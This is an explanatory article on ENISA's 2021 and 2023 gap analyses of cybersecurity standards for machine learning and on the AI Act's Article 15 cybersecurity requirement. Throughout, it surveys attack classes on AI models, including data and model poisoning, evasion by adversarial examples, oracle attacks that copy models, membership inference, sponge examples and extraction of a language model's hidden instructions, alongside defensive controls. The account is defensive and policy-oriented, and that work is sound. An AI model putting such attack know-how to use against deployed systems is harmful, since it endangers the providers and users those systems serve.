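# ENISA's gap analyses of cybersecurity standards for artificial intelligence

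## ENISA, technical standards and the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) is the EU's expert body on digital security. Between 2020 and 2023 it published a series of reports on the security of artificial intelligence. Two of them are gap analyses, which compare existing security measures and standards with what is needed to counter a set of threats or comply with a law. The threats exploit machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. An attacker can corrupt the data, craft an input that the model misreads, or copy the model by querying it repeatedly. Most security standards in use today were written for ordinary software, and ENISA examined how well they protect systems that learn. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of certain AI systems to defend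 them against such attacks.

The EU set up ENISA in 2004 and strengthened it with the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. The agency contributes to EU policy on cybersecurity, prepares certification schemes and works with the member states. It does not make law, and no company has to follow its reports. ENISA's second gap analysis, *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow, 2023), offers its findings "for information purposes only" and addresses them mainly to standards bodies and to the public authorities that regulate AI. The European Commission and its Joint Research Centre commented on the drafts. ENISA's advice changes what companies do if the people who write standards and laws take it up.

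### What ENISA counts as the security of AI

"AI and cybersecurity" can mean several things, and ENISA separated them at the start. ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a survey of threats that the agency prepared with a working group from industry, universities and national authorities, distinguishes three dimensions:

- Cybersecurity for AI concerns the weaknesses of AI models and algorithms themselves, such as manipulated training data or attacks on the computing infrastructure that runs the system.
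- AI to support cybersecurity means AI as a defender's tool, for example in malware analysis or email scanning.
- Malicious use of AI means AI as an attacker's tool, for example in password cracking or the mass creation of fake social media accounts.

The gap analyses concern cybersecurity for AI. This category overlaps somewhat with malicious use, where ENISA also places attacks that subvert an existing AI system. For example, using one model to search for inputs that fool another would fall under both. The overlap matters little when comparing standards, because the system that needs protection is the same whatever tools the attacker uses.

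Within that dimension, ENISA sorts attacks by the three classic goals of information security. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to it, integrity means keeping it unaltered, and availability means keeping it usable when needed. Bezombes and colleagues apply each goal to machine learning. Leaking a model's parameters, the internal numbers set by training, breaches confidentiality. Altering training data to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction breaches integrity. A "sponge example", an input built to make the model compute for so long that it may stop serving anyone else, threatens availability.

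### Kinds of standard, and who writes them

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements, guidance or test methods its members have agreed on. Using a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. There are several kinds of security standard, and a certificate for one kind can easily be mistaken for evidence of meeting another.

Management-system standards apply to organisations. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to assess its information-security risks, decide how to treat them, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. ISO 9001 does the same for quality. A certificate under either standard shows that the company runs such a process, not that any particular product can withstand an attack.

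A control catalogue lists security controls to put in place. These are organisational or technical measures that prevent, detect or limit attacks, such as restricting who can change a file or logging every change. ISO/IEC 27002 describes such controls and explains how to implement them. Companies usually read it together with ISO/IEC 27001 and choose the controls that their risk assessment calls for. SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a much longer catalogue, written mainly for US federal government information systems.

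ISO/IEC 15408, often called the Common Criteria, sets criteria for evaluating a product's security. The developer states which security functions the product has and which threats they counter, and an evaluator checks the product against that statement.

A company that sells software for reading X-rays, for example, may hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which shows that it manages security risks in an orderly way. It may also have adopted a rule from ISO/IEC 27002 that only a few employees can alter the training images. But checking whether the finished software has the protections its maker describes requires an evaluation of the software itself, such as one under ISO/IEC 15408, and that evaluation covers only the protections the maker chose to describe. Because the AI Act's requirements apply to the system, the difference between certifying a company and evaluating a product recurs throughout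 ENISA's second analysis.

The "ISO/IEC" in these names stands for the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which write information-technology standards together. Their joint subcommittee SC 27 deals with security, and SC 42 deals with artificial intelligence. The European standards committees CEN and CENELEC likewise run separate joint technical committees for cybersecurity and data protection (JTC 13) and for AI (JTC 21). Both often start from international texts, which they can turn into European standards under the Vienna and Frankfurt cooperation agreements. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has had a group on securing AI since 2019. According to ENISA, this group did preparatory work, writing reports on threats and mitigations that could later lead to binding specifications.

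Many other bodies also work on AI standards. Bezombes and colleagues cite an inventory of more than 250 AI-related standards documents and think it probably misses many more. They confine their own analysis mainly to ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and ETSI because they were looking for standards that the EU can harmonise.

### Presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that CEN, CENELEC or ETSI drafts and adopts at the Commission's request to support a piece of EU law. If the Commission then cites the standard in the *Official Journal of the European Union*, authorities must presume that a company which follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 27001 does not by itself create this "presumption of conformity". The presumption is limited to what the standard covers, so if a standard on AI security did not address stolen models, following it would not show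 that a company meets a legal requirement on that point.

The arrangement lets legislators write short, general requirements and leave the engineering to specialists. But a gap in the standards makes compliance harder for the provider, the company that develops an AI system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name. Without a harmonised standard, the provider still has to meet the requirement, but must work out alone how to meet it, document the reasoning, and hope that the assessor or the market surveillance authority agrees. The Commission can fill the gap with its own rules, called common specifications, but until it does, two providers with the same product may reach different conclusions about how to comply.

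A gap in the standards can also prevent some manufacturers from using the cheaper route to market. Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer do its own conformity assessment (the check that a product meets the law) if it has applied harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets a manufacturer whose product contains a high-risk AI system keep that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of the Act's requirements for such systems. Those requirements include cybersecurity, so one missing standard could mean that an otherwise well-documented product needs an outside assessor.

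In *Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement of its second gap analysis, ENISA said that standards would support compliance with the AI Act, as they do for many other EU laws.

### Article 15, from draft to law

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 21 April 2021, was the first draft of the AI Act. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on high-risk AI systems, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes these duties as ethical principles that the legislators made legally binding. A system is high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as border control or the operation of critical infrastructure. It is also high-risk if it is a product,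 or the safety component of a product, that falls under the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, and needs a third-party assessment.

Bezombes and colleagues point out that security specialists treat risk as a function of how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do, but the AI Act classifies systems first by their intended use. Its cybersecurity requirement applies only to systems that already qualify as high-risk, so a heavily attacked system with a harmless purpose is not covered.

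Article 15 of the AI Act contains the cybersecurity requirement, alongside rules on accuracy and robustness. In the final text, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces, paragraph 4 covers robustness, meaning resilience to unintended errors, faults and inconsistencies, while paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity, which concerns deliberate attempts to make a system fail. ENISA wrote its gap analyses when only the draft Act existed, and legislators changed the cybersecurity paragraph before adopting it.

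| | Draft of 2021 | Final Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|
| What attackers must not be able to alter | Use or performance | Use, outputs or performance |
| What the measures must do | Prevent and control for attacks | Prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks |
| Attacks on training | Data poisoning | Data poisoning and model poisoning |
| Attacks through inputs | Adversarial examples | Adversarial examples or model evasion |
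| Attacks on secrecy | None named | Confidentiality attacks |
| Remaining category | Model flaws | Model flaws |

Data poisoning means manipulating the training data. Model poisoning, which the legislators added, means tampering with pre-trained components used in training. The addition matters because few developers build everything themselves, and a company that adapts a downloaded model could end up with a compromised system even if its own data is clean. Adversarial examples, also called "model evasion", are inputs designed to make a finished model err.

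Confidentiality attacks are the larger extension. The two kinds of attack named in the draft, poisoning and adversarial examples, both target integrity. An attacker who copies a model by querying it, or who works out whether a certain person's record was in the training data, alters nothing. The opening sentence of the final paragraph still concerns attempts to "alter" a system, so the duty to guard against such attacks rests largely on the words "confidentiality attacks", which the legislators added to the list. The recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya prints beside the article supports a broad reading, since it lists membership inference, the attack on training records, as an example of a cyberattack on a trained model. Availability remains the one security goal without a named attack. A sponge example presumably counts as an attempt to alter "performance", though the text leaves that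 to interpretation.

A provider could read the draft as requiring only defences built in before sale. The added verbs "detect", "respond to" and "resolve" describe work done while the system is in use, such as monitoring, incident handling and repair. A standard that covers only design and training would not address that work. The word "outputs" closes a smaller gap, because an adversarial example may change a single decision while barely affecting the system's average performance.

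Both the draft and the final Act require measures against AI-specific attacks "where appropriate" and technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. Neither version defines "model flaws" or sets a threshold, such as a share of adversarial inputs that a system must withstand. Yet the draft's Article 13, as Bezombes and colleagues quote it, obliged providers to state in the instructions for use the level of cybersecurity against which they had tested the system, which requires some way to measure that level. The final Article 15 tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, but not for cybersecurity. Nearly all the technical content of the requirement therefore has to come from standards. The draft European standard, which iTeh Standards lists as *prEN 18282*, covers the attacks listed in Article 15(5).

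### When the requirement applies

As of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 15(5). The Act originally applied the high-risk requirements from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems. The amending regulation of July 2026, which came into force six days before the first date, postponed all the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It did not change the wording of Article 15.

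The lack of standards, which ENISA had described in 2023 as a technical problem, was a main reason for postponing the law. In the amendment's recitals, the European Union blames delays in standards, common specifications and guidance, along with the slow appointment of national authorities, and concludes that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs too much.

A provider that has lawfully placed one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model, and the requirements apply to that system only after its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Machinery is now regulated separately. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028.

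### Four ENISA reports by date

- December 2020: *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* maps the assets of an AI system and the threats to them.
- December 2021: *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* matches security controls to threats against machine learning.
- March 2023: *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* compares published and planned standards with those threats and with the draft AI Act.
- June 2023: *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* arranges good practice in layers, from general security to AI-specific and sector-specific measures.

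## The 2021 report: matching security controls to machine-learning threats

ENISA's threat landscape of December 2020 lists the threats to AI systems and the things they endanger, both of which are needed to match controls to threats. It divides the life of an AI system into twelve phases, from defining a business goal through data collection, training and deployment to checking whether the system was worth its cost. For each phase it lists the assets, meaning anything valuable enough to need protection, in six categories: data, models, actors (the people and companies involved), processes, tools and computing environments, and "artefacts" such as access lists and model designs.

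ENISA listed 74 threats to these assets in eight categories, from deliberate abuse to natural disasters and legal action. Some threats appear in more than one category because an engineer can cause the same damage carelessly or on purpose. One threat involves a group of sensors with permission to update a dataset. If an administrator adds that group to many other groups, it becomes hard to work out what each sensor is allowed to do, and an untrusted source may get more access than anyone intended. The same mistake can happen on any office network, but here it may let an attacker reach a model's training data.

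ENISA's method had five steps: setting security objectives, mapping the system, and identifying its assets, threats and vulnerabilities. The agency largely left identifying vulnerabilities for later, since they depend on how people use the system. Under ISO/IEC 27005, the risk-management standard that ENISA cites, a risk arises when a threat exploits a vulnerability of an asset, so a developer who knows the threats but not the vulnerabilities does not yet know what to fix.

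ETSI also used the landscape in its report GR SAI 005, which surveys ways to mitigate the threats ENISA had identified, according to the telecoms news site The Fast Mode. The European Commission's *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity* traces ENISA's 2021 study to the need, identified in the landscape, to make machine-learning algorithms resilient to manipulated data and inputs.

### How ENISA built its lists

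ENISA's *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) lists the missing vulnerabilities and adds controls. It covers only machine learning and is meant to help project teams decide what to protect and how. ENISA ran no experiments for the report but analysed more than 200 documents, about a hundred of them on security. At each stage, it consulted the working group that had helped with the 2020 landscape. ENISA's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the report, lists the European bodies represented in the group: two Commission departments, Europol, the European Defence Agency, the agency that runs the EU's large justice and home-affairs databases, and ETSI.

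ENISA began by classifying 40 commonly used algorithms (the annex lists 42) by field of use, type of data and way of learning. In supervised learning, an algorithm learns from examples that come with the right answer, such as photographs labelled "cat" or "dog". Unsupervised algorithms find patterns in unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning works by trial and error, with a reward for success. ENISA also recorded whether each algorithm gives a probability with its answers and whether a person can understand its decisions. The agency values understandable decisions because they build trust and are easier for investigators to analyse afterwards.

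This classification was meant to link threats and controls to kinds of algorithm, but ENISA concluded that its controls apply to all the algorithms and that only the implementation differs. For instance, defensive distillation, a training technique intended to make a model harder to mislead, is specific to neural networks.

ENISA then took the threats in the 2020 landscape as a starting point, added to them from the research literature, and arrived at six threats with seven sub-threats:

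- Evasion means making small changes to an input that cause a large change in the model's output. The sub-threat is evasion by an attacker who knows some or all of the model's internals and can calculate the most effective change.
- An oracle attack means sending a model carefully chosen inputs and studying its answers, in order to learn about the model or its training data.
- Poisoning covers tampering with data and with models alike. The sub-threat is label modification, in which the attacker corrupts the answers attached to training examples.
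- Model or data disclosure means a leak, for example through weak access control or a handling error. Leaked data and leaked model parameters are separate sub-threats.
- Compromise of application components means tampering with a part or development tool of the application, such as an open-source library.
- Failure or malfunction means that the application breaks down or becomes unavailable. The sub-threats are human error, denial of service through malformed inputs or sponge examples, and staff who do not report a security incident.

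Leaks, compromised libraries and outages affect all software. ENISA included them because an application that uses machine learning has ordinary weaknesses as well as new ones, and listing only the new ones would give "a partial picture of the security work needed".

ENISA listed the vulnerabilities that let each threat succeed, and the same vulnerability can enable several threats. Poor management of access rights appears under every threat except evasion. This makes sense because an attacker can send a misleading input through a channel that the system leaves open on purpose, or put an object in front of a camera. ENISA derived 37 controls from the vulnerabilities, drawing on the literature and on the controls it judged most relevant in ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 27002 and NIST's SP 800-53. The working group reviewed the result.

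### Three groups of controls

Eleven of the 37 controls are organisational. They apply to machine learning the same practices a well-run company already uses for its other systems: limiting each user's access to what the job needs, keeping documentation, listing assets and their owners, and planning for recovery after an attack. Most of their definitions begin with "As all applications", and ENISA marks all eleven as relevant at each of the ten stages of its machine-learning life cycle.

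Ten more controls are technical. Some, such as checking libraries for known flaws or protecting test environments, would suit any software project. Others deal with data, for example by removing suspicious samples from a training set.

The remaining sixteen controls are specific to machine learning. Several change how developers train the model. Developers can add adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to handle them, or apply differential privacy, a mathematical criterion that limits how much a model reveals about any one person's record. They can also use federated learning, in which several servers train a shared model without exchanging their data. Other controls act on the finished model. For example, developers can add random noise to incoming data or return an answer without its probability.

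In Annex B, ENISA matches threats to security controls. For example, one row covers the threat of evasion and the vulnerability "Lack of detection of abnormal inputs", and lists two controls. The first is a tool that detects whether an input is an adversarial example. The second is to include machine-learning applications in the company's processes for detecting and responding to security incidents.

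Annex C then gives examples of how to implement each control. For the detection tool, ENISA suggests a detector subnetwork, a small neural network attached to the main one and trained to recognise manipulated inputs, and cites two research papers. For the incident process, it draws on ISO/IEC 27001/2 and SP 800-53. The definition of this control includes collecting logs and setting up rules to detect attacks, but the examples are a business continuity plan, a disaster recovery plan, backups and a public relations strategy for the recovery period. ENISA gives the same examples, word for word, for a different control on cyber-resilience. They would help a company recover from a successful attack but would not detect an abnormal input, so the row relies entirely on the two papers for that.

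### What the controls rest on

ENISA does not add up Annex C. Counting its rows, and sorting each control by the examples given for it, produces the following totals:

| Group of controls | Examples from ISO/IEC 27001/2 and SP 800-53 | Research literature only | No example | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Technical | 7 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Specific to machine learning | 3 | 12 | 1 | 16 |
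| All | 21 | 14 | 2 | 37 |

ENISA gives only reference numbers, without describing a technique, for two of the fourteen controls in the literature column: federated learning and choosing models whose weaknesses transfer less easily to other models. The two controls without any example are assessing how exposed a model is and ensuring that it can cope with its operating environment.

The split partly reflects how ENISA built the annex. ENISA said it would take examples of general controls from the standards and examples of machine-learning controls from the literature, so an empty standards column does not prove that it searched the standards and found nothing. It departed from this plan in five cases. Two technical controls, both for checking training data, have examples only from research. Three machine-learning controls have examples from the standards: training staff, auditing security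 regularly, and reducing the information available about a model. All three are ordinary management tasks with new content. A standard can require staff training, for example, but the material on poisoning has to come from elsewhere.

Other evidence supports the overall pattern. ENISA says that the machine-learning controls have not been validated in depth and that their implementation has not been standardised. Kawamoto, Miyake and colleagues (2023) go further in *Threats, Vulnerabilities, and Controls of Machine Learning Based Systems*, a survey from a Japanese research institute and an industrial company. They state that the ISO/IEC 27000 series, the Common Criteria, NIST's guide to risk assessment and the IEC 62443 standards for industrial control systems had not addressed security specific to machine learning. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems*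 (2025) likewise separates cases where conventional controls might suffice from those that require new defences, such as adversarial training and differential privacy.

The total of 21 out of 37 is still a poor measure of how well the standards protect a system, because it gives every control the same weight. "Ensure ML applications comply with security policies" counts as much as adding adversarial examples to the training data. Combining the two annexes and sorting the controls by threat is more informative:

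| Threat, with its sub-threats | Examples from standards | Literature only | No example | Controls listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 4 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| Oracle attacks | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Poisoning | 7 | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| Model or data disclosure | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Compromised components | 14 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Failure or malfunction | 11 | 3 | 1 | 15 |

Many controls counter more than one threat, so the last column adds up to more than 37. The evasion row corrects one entry in the annex, where ENISA printed a vulnerability, the lack of a process for keeping components secure, instead of a control. The table assumes the intended control was maintaining security levels over time, because the annex links that control to the same vulnerability elsewhere.

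Evasion and compromised components differ most in how far the standards support their controls. Five controls address evasion in the model itself: detecting adversarial examples, choosing a more resilient design, training on adversarial examples, modifying inputs, and using models to which attacks transfer less easily. Only the literature supports these five. The four controls that the standards support are staff awareness, incident handling, regular audits and keeping details of the model from outsiders. These may make an attack less likely or less harmful, but they do not change how the model responds to a misleading input.

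For compromised components, the standards provide examples for fourteen of the fifteen controls. The exception is the control that limits what a model reveals in its answers. A software library with a known flaw is a familiar problem, and so are the remedies: an inventory, regular scans, patches and security clauses in suppliers' contracts.

The standards partly cover poisoning. They help control who can access the training data, but ENISA relies on research for ways to tell whether someone has already altered it.

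Even where the annex cites standards, they may only partly address the control. One control is to use reliable sources of data, and ENISA gives the example of a project that wants to use labelled images from a public library and needs to know whether it can trust the people who labelled them. The example from the standards is to keep a complete inventory of connections with external systems, which would show where the images came from but not whether the labels are right. The count of 21 controls with examples from standards is therefore a generous estimate of how much those standards help against attacks on machine learning.

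### Three warnings from ENISA

ENISA warns that none of the controls on its list offers complete protection against attacks specific to machine learning. It adds that an attacker who knows about a defence may adapt and get round it, though the defence can still make the attack harder. For example, ENISA recommends hiding information about a model, but points out that attackers have often needed very little information and can sometimes make up for the model's terse answers by sending more queries.

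The agency also warns that nobody evaluates these defences in a standardised way. ENISA lists five variants of adversarial training alone, and developers have no common measure for choosing among them. It asks for benchmarks that compare defences on equal terms, and says these should be enforced so that developers use the methods that perform best. Benchmarks matter most for evasion, where developers rely heavily on techniques from research papers and have no established standard to follow.

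Finally, security controls often reduce performance. Differential privacy can make a model much less accurate, and noise added to confuse an attacker may also degrade the answers given to honest users. STRIP, a check for poisoned models, may take too much computing time to use on large datasets. Security can also conflict with other goals. ENISA wants models that people can understand, even if that means simplifying them, yet it warns that decisions that are easier to follow can be easier to manipulate. It leaves such choices to a risk assessment for each use. That is sensible advice for a hospital or bank with specialists on its staff, but two competent teams could follow it and choose different controls.

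### Limits of the method

The threat list is limited by the research it draws on. ENISA acknowledges that papers on supervised learning dominate, and that it therefore has more examples of defences for it. Half of the 42 algorithms in its annex are supervised, including GPT-3, a large language model that ENISA describes as producing human-like text but files under classification. The attacks ENISA describes mostly suit models that sort inputs into categories or predict a number, and fit less well when the output is an essay or code. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to attacks, includes the extraction of a language model's hidden instructions, which ENISA's list does not name. The guide also has a category for code injection, which ENISA would presumably treat as a compromised component.

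The analysis excludes attacks on supporting infrastructure, such as the cloud service on which a model runs. This was a reasonable way to keep the study manageable, since other ENISA reports deal with cloud computing and networks, but it means that a company cannot use the 37 controls as a complete checklist. The exclusion also affects the count, because general security standards are probably strongest on infrastructure.

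Another problem is that ENISA worded several vulnerabilities as missing controls. The report matches "Lack of training based on adversarial attacks" with training on adversarial examples, and "Lack of control for poisoning" with a control for poisoning. Vulnerabilities defined this way always have a remedy, so the table cannot reveal a weakness for which nobody has found one.

Kawamoto and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from assets. They identify twelve, from the original source of the data to the system's output, and ask what could go wrong with each and which controls exist. They use a symbol to mark controls that researchers have not studied enough. They also list twelve kinds of stakeholder and find hundreds of possible combinations of who supplies what, any of which may give a different party the chance to attack. They claim their taxonomy covers a wider range of threats and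 damage than earlier ones, including ENISA's. For example, ENISA defines poisoning as an attack on the algorithm's behaviour, while Kawamoto and colleagues also include poisoning that makes a model waste computing resources or leak confidential information.

The Japanese taxonomy also separates conventional threats from those specific to machine learning more clearly than ENISA does. It treats stealing a model by breaking into a server as conventional theft, and copying the model through its inputs and outputs as a machine-learning threat. ENISA makes a similar distinction between disclosure and oracle attacks, but acknowledges in a footnote that an oracle attack could count as a form of disclosure. The Japanese taxonomy covers only supervised learning with training in one place, and it leaves conventional threats to existing standards, so a project team would still need something like ENISA's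 organisational controls as well.

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, calls ENISA's threat landscape descriptive rather than operational, because it does not help a company turn a technical event into an expected financial loss. The 2021 report partly addresses this criticism by adding vulnerabilities and controls. It still does not estimate how often each attack occurs or what it costs, and its 37 controls include no guidance on where a company with a small budget should begin.

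Huwyler tried to supply such evidence by sorting 133 incidents, reported to a public database between May and November 2025, into nine categories. Misuse, which includes deepfakes and attempts to get a chatbot to break its rules, accounted for 81 incidents. Another 36 involved unreliable output, and seven came through the supply chain. The other six categories, which include poisoning, adversarial inputs and model theft, accounted for the remaining nine. ENISA's main threats thus barely appear in the public record, but the figures are better evidence of which incidents become public than of what attackers do. A company may never notice that someone has copied its model, and it has little reason to announce that someone has poisoned its data. Huwyler makes a similar point about bias and gradual loss of accuracy, which companies often discover internally and do not disclose.

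Other tools have used ENISA's catalogue. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, software in which a developer draws a system's architecture and marks its assets. The program then searches ENISA's catalogue, the OWASP AI Exchange and MITRE ATLAS (a knowledge base of attacks on AI) for threats to those assets. The developer must then decide which of the suggested threats are relevant.

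The report's most serious weakness as a gap analysis is that it cites standards too broadly. All 21 controls with examples from standards refer to "ISO 27001/2" and "NIST 800-53" together as whole families, never to a numbered clause or control. A reader cannot tell which document contains the advice, or whether it is a requirement that an auditor would check or only guidance. *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security* (2020) had already observed that such standards give a high-level overview, and that judging a company's security means checking in detail whether each control is in place, works without errors, and serves the aims of the security policy. ENISA's annex does not give an assessor enough information to begin such an examination, or show a standards committee which clause to amend.

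## The 2023 report: how far general security standards cover AI

ENISA's second gap analysis starts from the standards, whereas its 2021 report started from threats and looked for controls to counter them. Bezombes and colleagues listed the standards that committees had published or planned by early 2023. They assessed how well these standards protect AI systems, first by the three security goals and then by the requirements of the draft AI Act. They concluded that general-purpose standards, though not written for AI, can meet part of the need if someone explains how to apply them.

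### Authors and scope

Two of the three authors have held senior posts in the committees whose work they examined. Patrick Bezombes was vice-chair of JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards. By 2025, Scott Cadzow chaired ETSI's committee on securing AI, according to UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI*. People in such posts often know what is in a draft long before outsiders can read it, but the two men were also partly judging their own committees' plans. ENISA's expert group on AI cybersecurity commented on the report and helped validate it.

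Five months before the report came out, Bezombes (2022) had already raised some of its findings in a talk, *European standardization in support of the European Artificial Intelligence regulation*. The talk named several challenges for the committees, including the lack of common terminology, the fit between general and sector-specific standards, and the competence of the bodies that test and certify AI. All three became recommendations in the report. Its list of gaps therefore reflects what committee members already thought was missing, as well as what was found by comparing documents.

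The report analyses only standards that the EU can harmonise, so a "gap" means that ISO/IEC, CEN-CENELEC and ETSI had nothing suitable, even if another organisation did. Bezombes and colleagues mention NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 and the rules that large software vendors set for their own AI products, but do not analyse them. Nor do they analyse an aviation standard on machine learning from the engineering body SAE International, although they call it one of the most interesting projects they found.

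The 2023 report gives two definitions of cybersecurity. The narrow one is protection against attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of an AI system's components, data and processes, from design to retirement. The broad one adds features that make a system trustworthy, such as good data, human oversight, accuracy and transparency. The report adopts the narrow definition but repeatedly returns to the broad one, because the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a person monitoring an AI system for malfunctions may also be the first to notice an attack.

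Europe's standards committees divide their work the same way. JTC 13, the cybersecurity committee, works on the narrow kind of security and JTC 21 on the broad kind. Bezombes and colleagues warn that the two fields could end up with rival standards for the same property, such as robustness, and that some requirements conflict. For instance, thorough documentation of a model helps its users but may also help an attacker.

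Even so, many of the Act's other requirements depend on security. The draft required high-risk systems to record events automatically, and security standards also call for organisations to keep logs and employ people who can analyse them. The logs probably contain sensitive information, so they need protection. Tools that check where data came from and whether anyone has changed it support the Act's rules on data quality.

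### What the inventory contains

One list in the report's annexes has 27 entries from the ISO/IEC 27000 series that CEN-CENELEC had identified as relevant to AI security. They cover topics such as incident handling, auditing, cloud services and staff competence, and none of their titles mentions AI. A second list has 33 international documents on AI and related subjects, of which 16 had been published. Only one has "security" in its title, and it covers the architecture of big-data systems.

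In early 2023, there were many international standards on security and a growing number on AI, but hardly any covered both. The committees were working on two documents to fill this gap: ISO/IEC 27090, on threats to AI systems, and ISO/IEC 27563, on security and privacy in particular uses of AI. Bezombes and colleagues thought it was too early to judge either.

Another annex compares 14 documents on JTC 21's list with ten requirements of the draft Act and marks which document is relevant to which requirement. Six have a mark under cybersecurity:

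| Document | Subject | Other requirements marked |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI concepts and terminology | All nine |
| ISO/IEC 23053 | A framework for describing machine-learning systems | All nine |
| ISO/IEC 5259-1 (draft) | Data quality: overview and terminology | All nine |
| ISO 9001 | Quality management in an organisation | Quality management |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Information-security management in an organisation | Quality management |
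| European standard on AI trustworthiness (planned for early 2025) | Robustness, accuracy, transparency and similar properties | Transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment; record-keeping with a question mark |

The first three standards in the table mainly provide terms and concepts. The next two cover how a company is run, and the last did not yet exist. None of the published standards set technical requirements for protecting a model against attack.

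The marks are also hard to interpret because Bezombes and colleagues do not say what a document must contain to earn one. A glossary counts as much as a set of requirements. Two documents on the robustness of neural networks are marked for robustness but not for cybersecurity, even though the report discusses one of them alongside research on adversarial examples, which the draft Act treats as a security matter.

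The annex on ETSI's work has similar oddities. It lists 21 documents, many of them about managing telecoms networks, and hardly any are marked in the cybersecurity column. ETSI's baseline security standard for connected consumer devices is marked only for risk management. The annex also leaves out the five reports that ETSI's group on securing AI had already published, including one on the data supply chain and another on defences, perhaps because they are only preparatory. Read on its own, the annex gives the impression that ETSI had done almost nothing on securing AI.

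Access to the documents was a more basic difficulty. Bezombes and colleagues report that, for the wider landscape of more than 250 documents, it was almost impossible to see the contents, especially of drafts, and that they could not judge relevance or maturity "beyond their titles". This does not apply to every standard in the annexes, since they clearly knew the main ones well and committee members can usually read their own committee's drafts. Still, a title is poor evidence that something is missing. A standard called "data quality" may contain a useful check for poisoned data, and one called "security" may not cover models at all. The annexes give no clause numbers that would let a reader check what a standard covers.

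Two months later, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) reached a similar overall result in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*. Working for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, they compared JTC 21's planned standards with the draft Act. They found that the international standards under consideration already covered the requirements in part, and that European standards were due to fill many of the remaining gaps. Their study dealt with all the requirements for trustworthy AI, so it supports ENISA's general picture more than the agency's findings on security.

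### The argument from software

Bezombes and colleagues argue that an AI system is in essence software, so the security and quality standards that organisations have long used to protect software throughout its life can also be applied to AI, provided that guidance explains how. They consider ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27002 relevant to all three security goals, and ISO 9001 especially relevant to integrity and availability.

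Guidance is needed partly because general standards and AI developers use different terms. The report's example is data poisoning, a form of data manipulation. Software quality standards contain measures against data manipulation, but a developer who searches them for "poisoning" will find nothing. A short document could explain the connection, or a committee could add a sentence to the existing standard at its next revision.

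This approach is practical because many companies already work to ISO/IEC 27001 and auditors know how to check it. Adding guidance should also be quicker than agreeing on a new standard. ENISA's 2021 report also gives the argument some support, since it found examples in general standards for nearly all its controls against compromised components.

The report is inconsistent about how much general standards help with the risks facing AI. Its analysis says they help with "many of the risks", while its executive summary says "some". Its conclusion says they "can partially mitigate" the risks, and calls the idea that AI is in essence software an assumption. ENISA was more cautious still when it announced the report, writing that what applies to software "could be applicable to AI".

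The assumption matched the draft Act at the time, which defined an AI system as software developed with machine learning, logic-based methods or statistics. Legislators later dropped this wording. The final definition, reproduced in SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), covers a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs. In the European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), "machine" includes both hardware and software.

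### Limits that guidance can largely remove

Bezombes and colleagues set out several limits to their own argument. Some exist only because nobody has yet written the necessary instructions, but others give reason to doubt that AI is like other software.

An AI system includes more than software. It also needs hardware, infrastructure, and people and procedures to run it, and the report says these other parts need their own guidance. The premise that AI is software is therefore incomplete, but the conclusion that general security standards apply to it largely holds, because organisations already have standards for protecting computers, buildings and staff accounts. For the same reason, the change in the legal definition matters less than it might seem.

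ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 are also limited because they apply to organisations, not systems. The same is true for ordinary software, so this limit isn't specific to AI. Bezombes and colleagues recommend analysing each system separately, because the relevant attacks depend on the system's purpose and where it operates. They name two documents that help with this: ISO/IEC 15408-1, the first part of the Common Criteria, and an ETSI method for analysing threats, vulnerabilities and risks.

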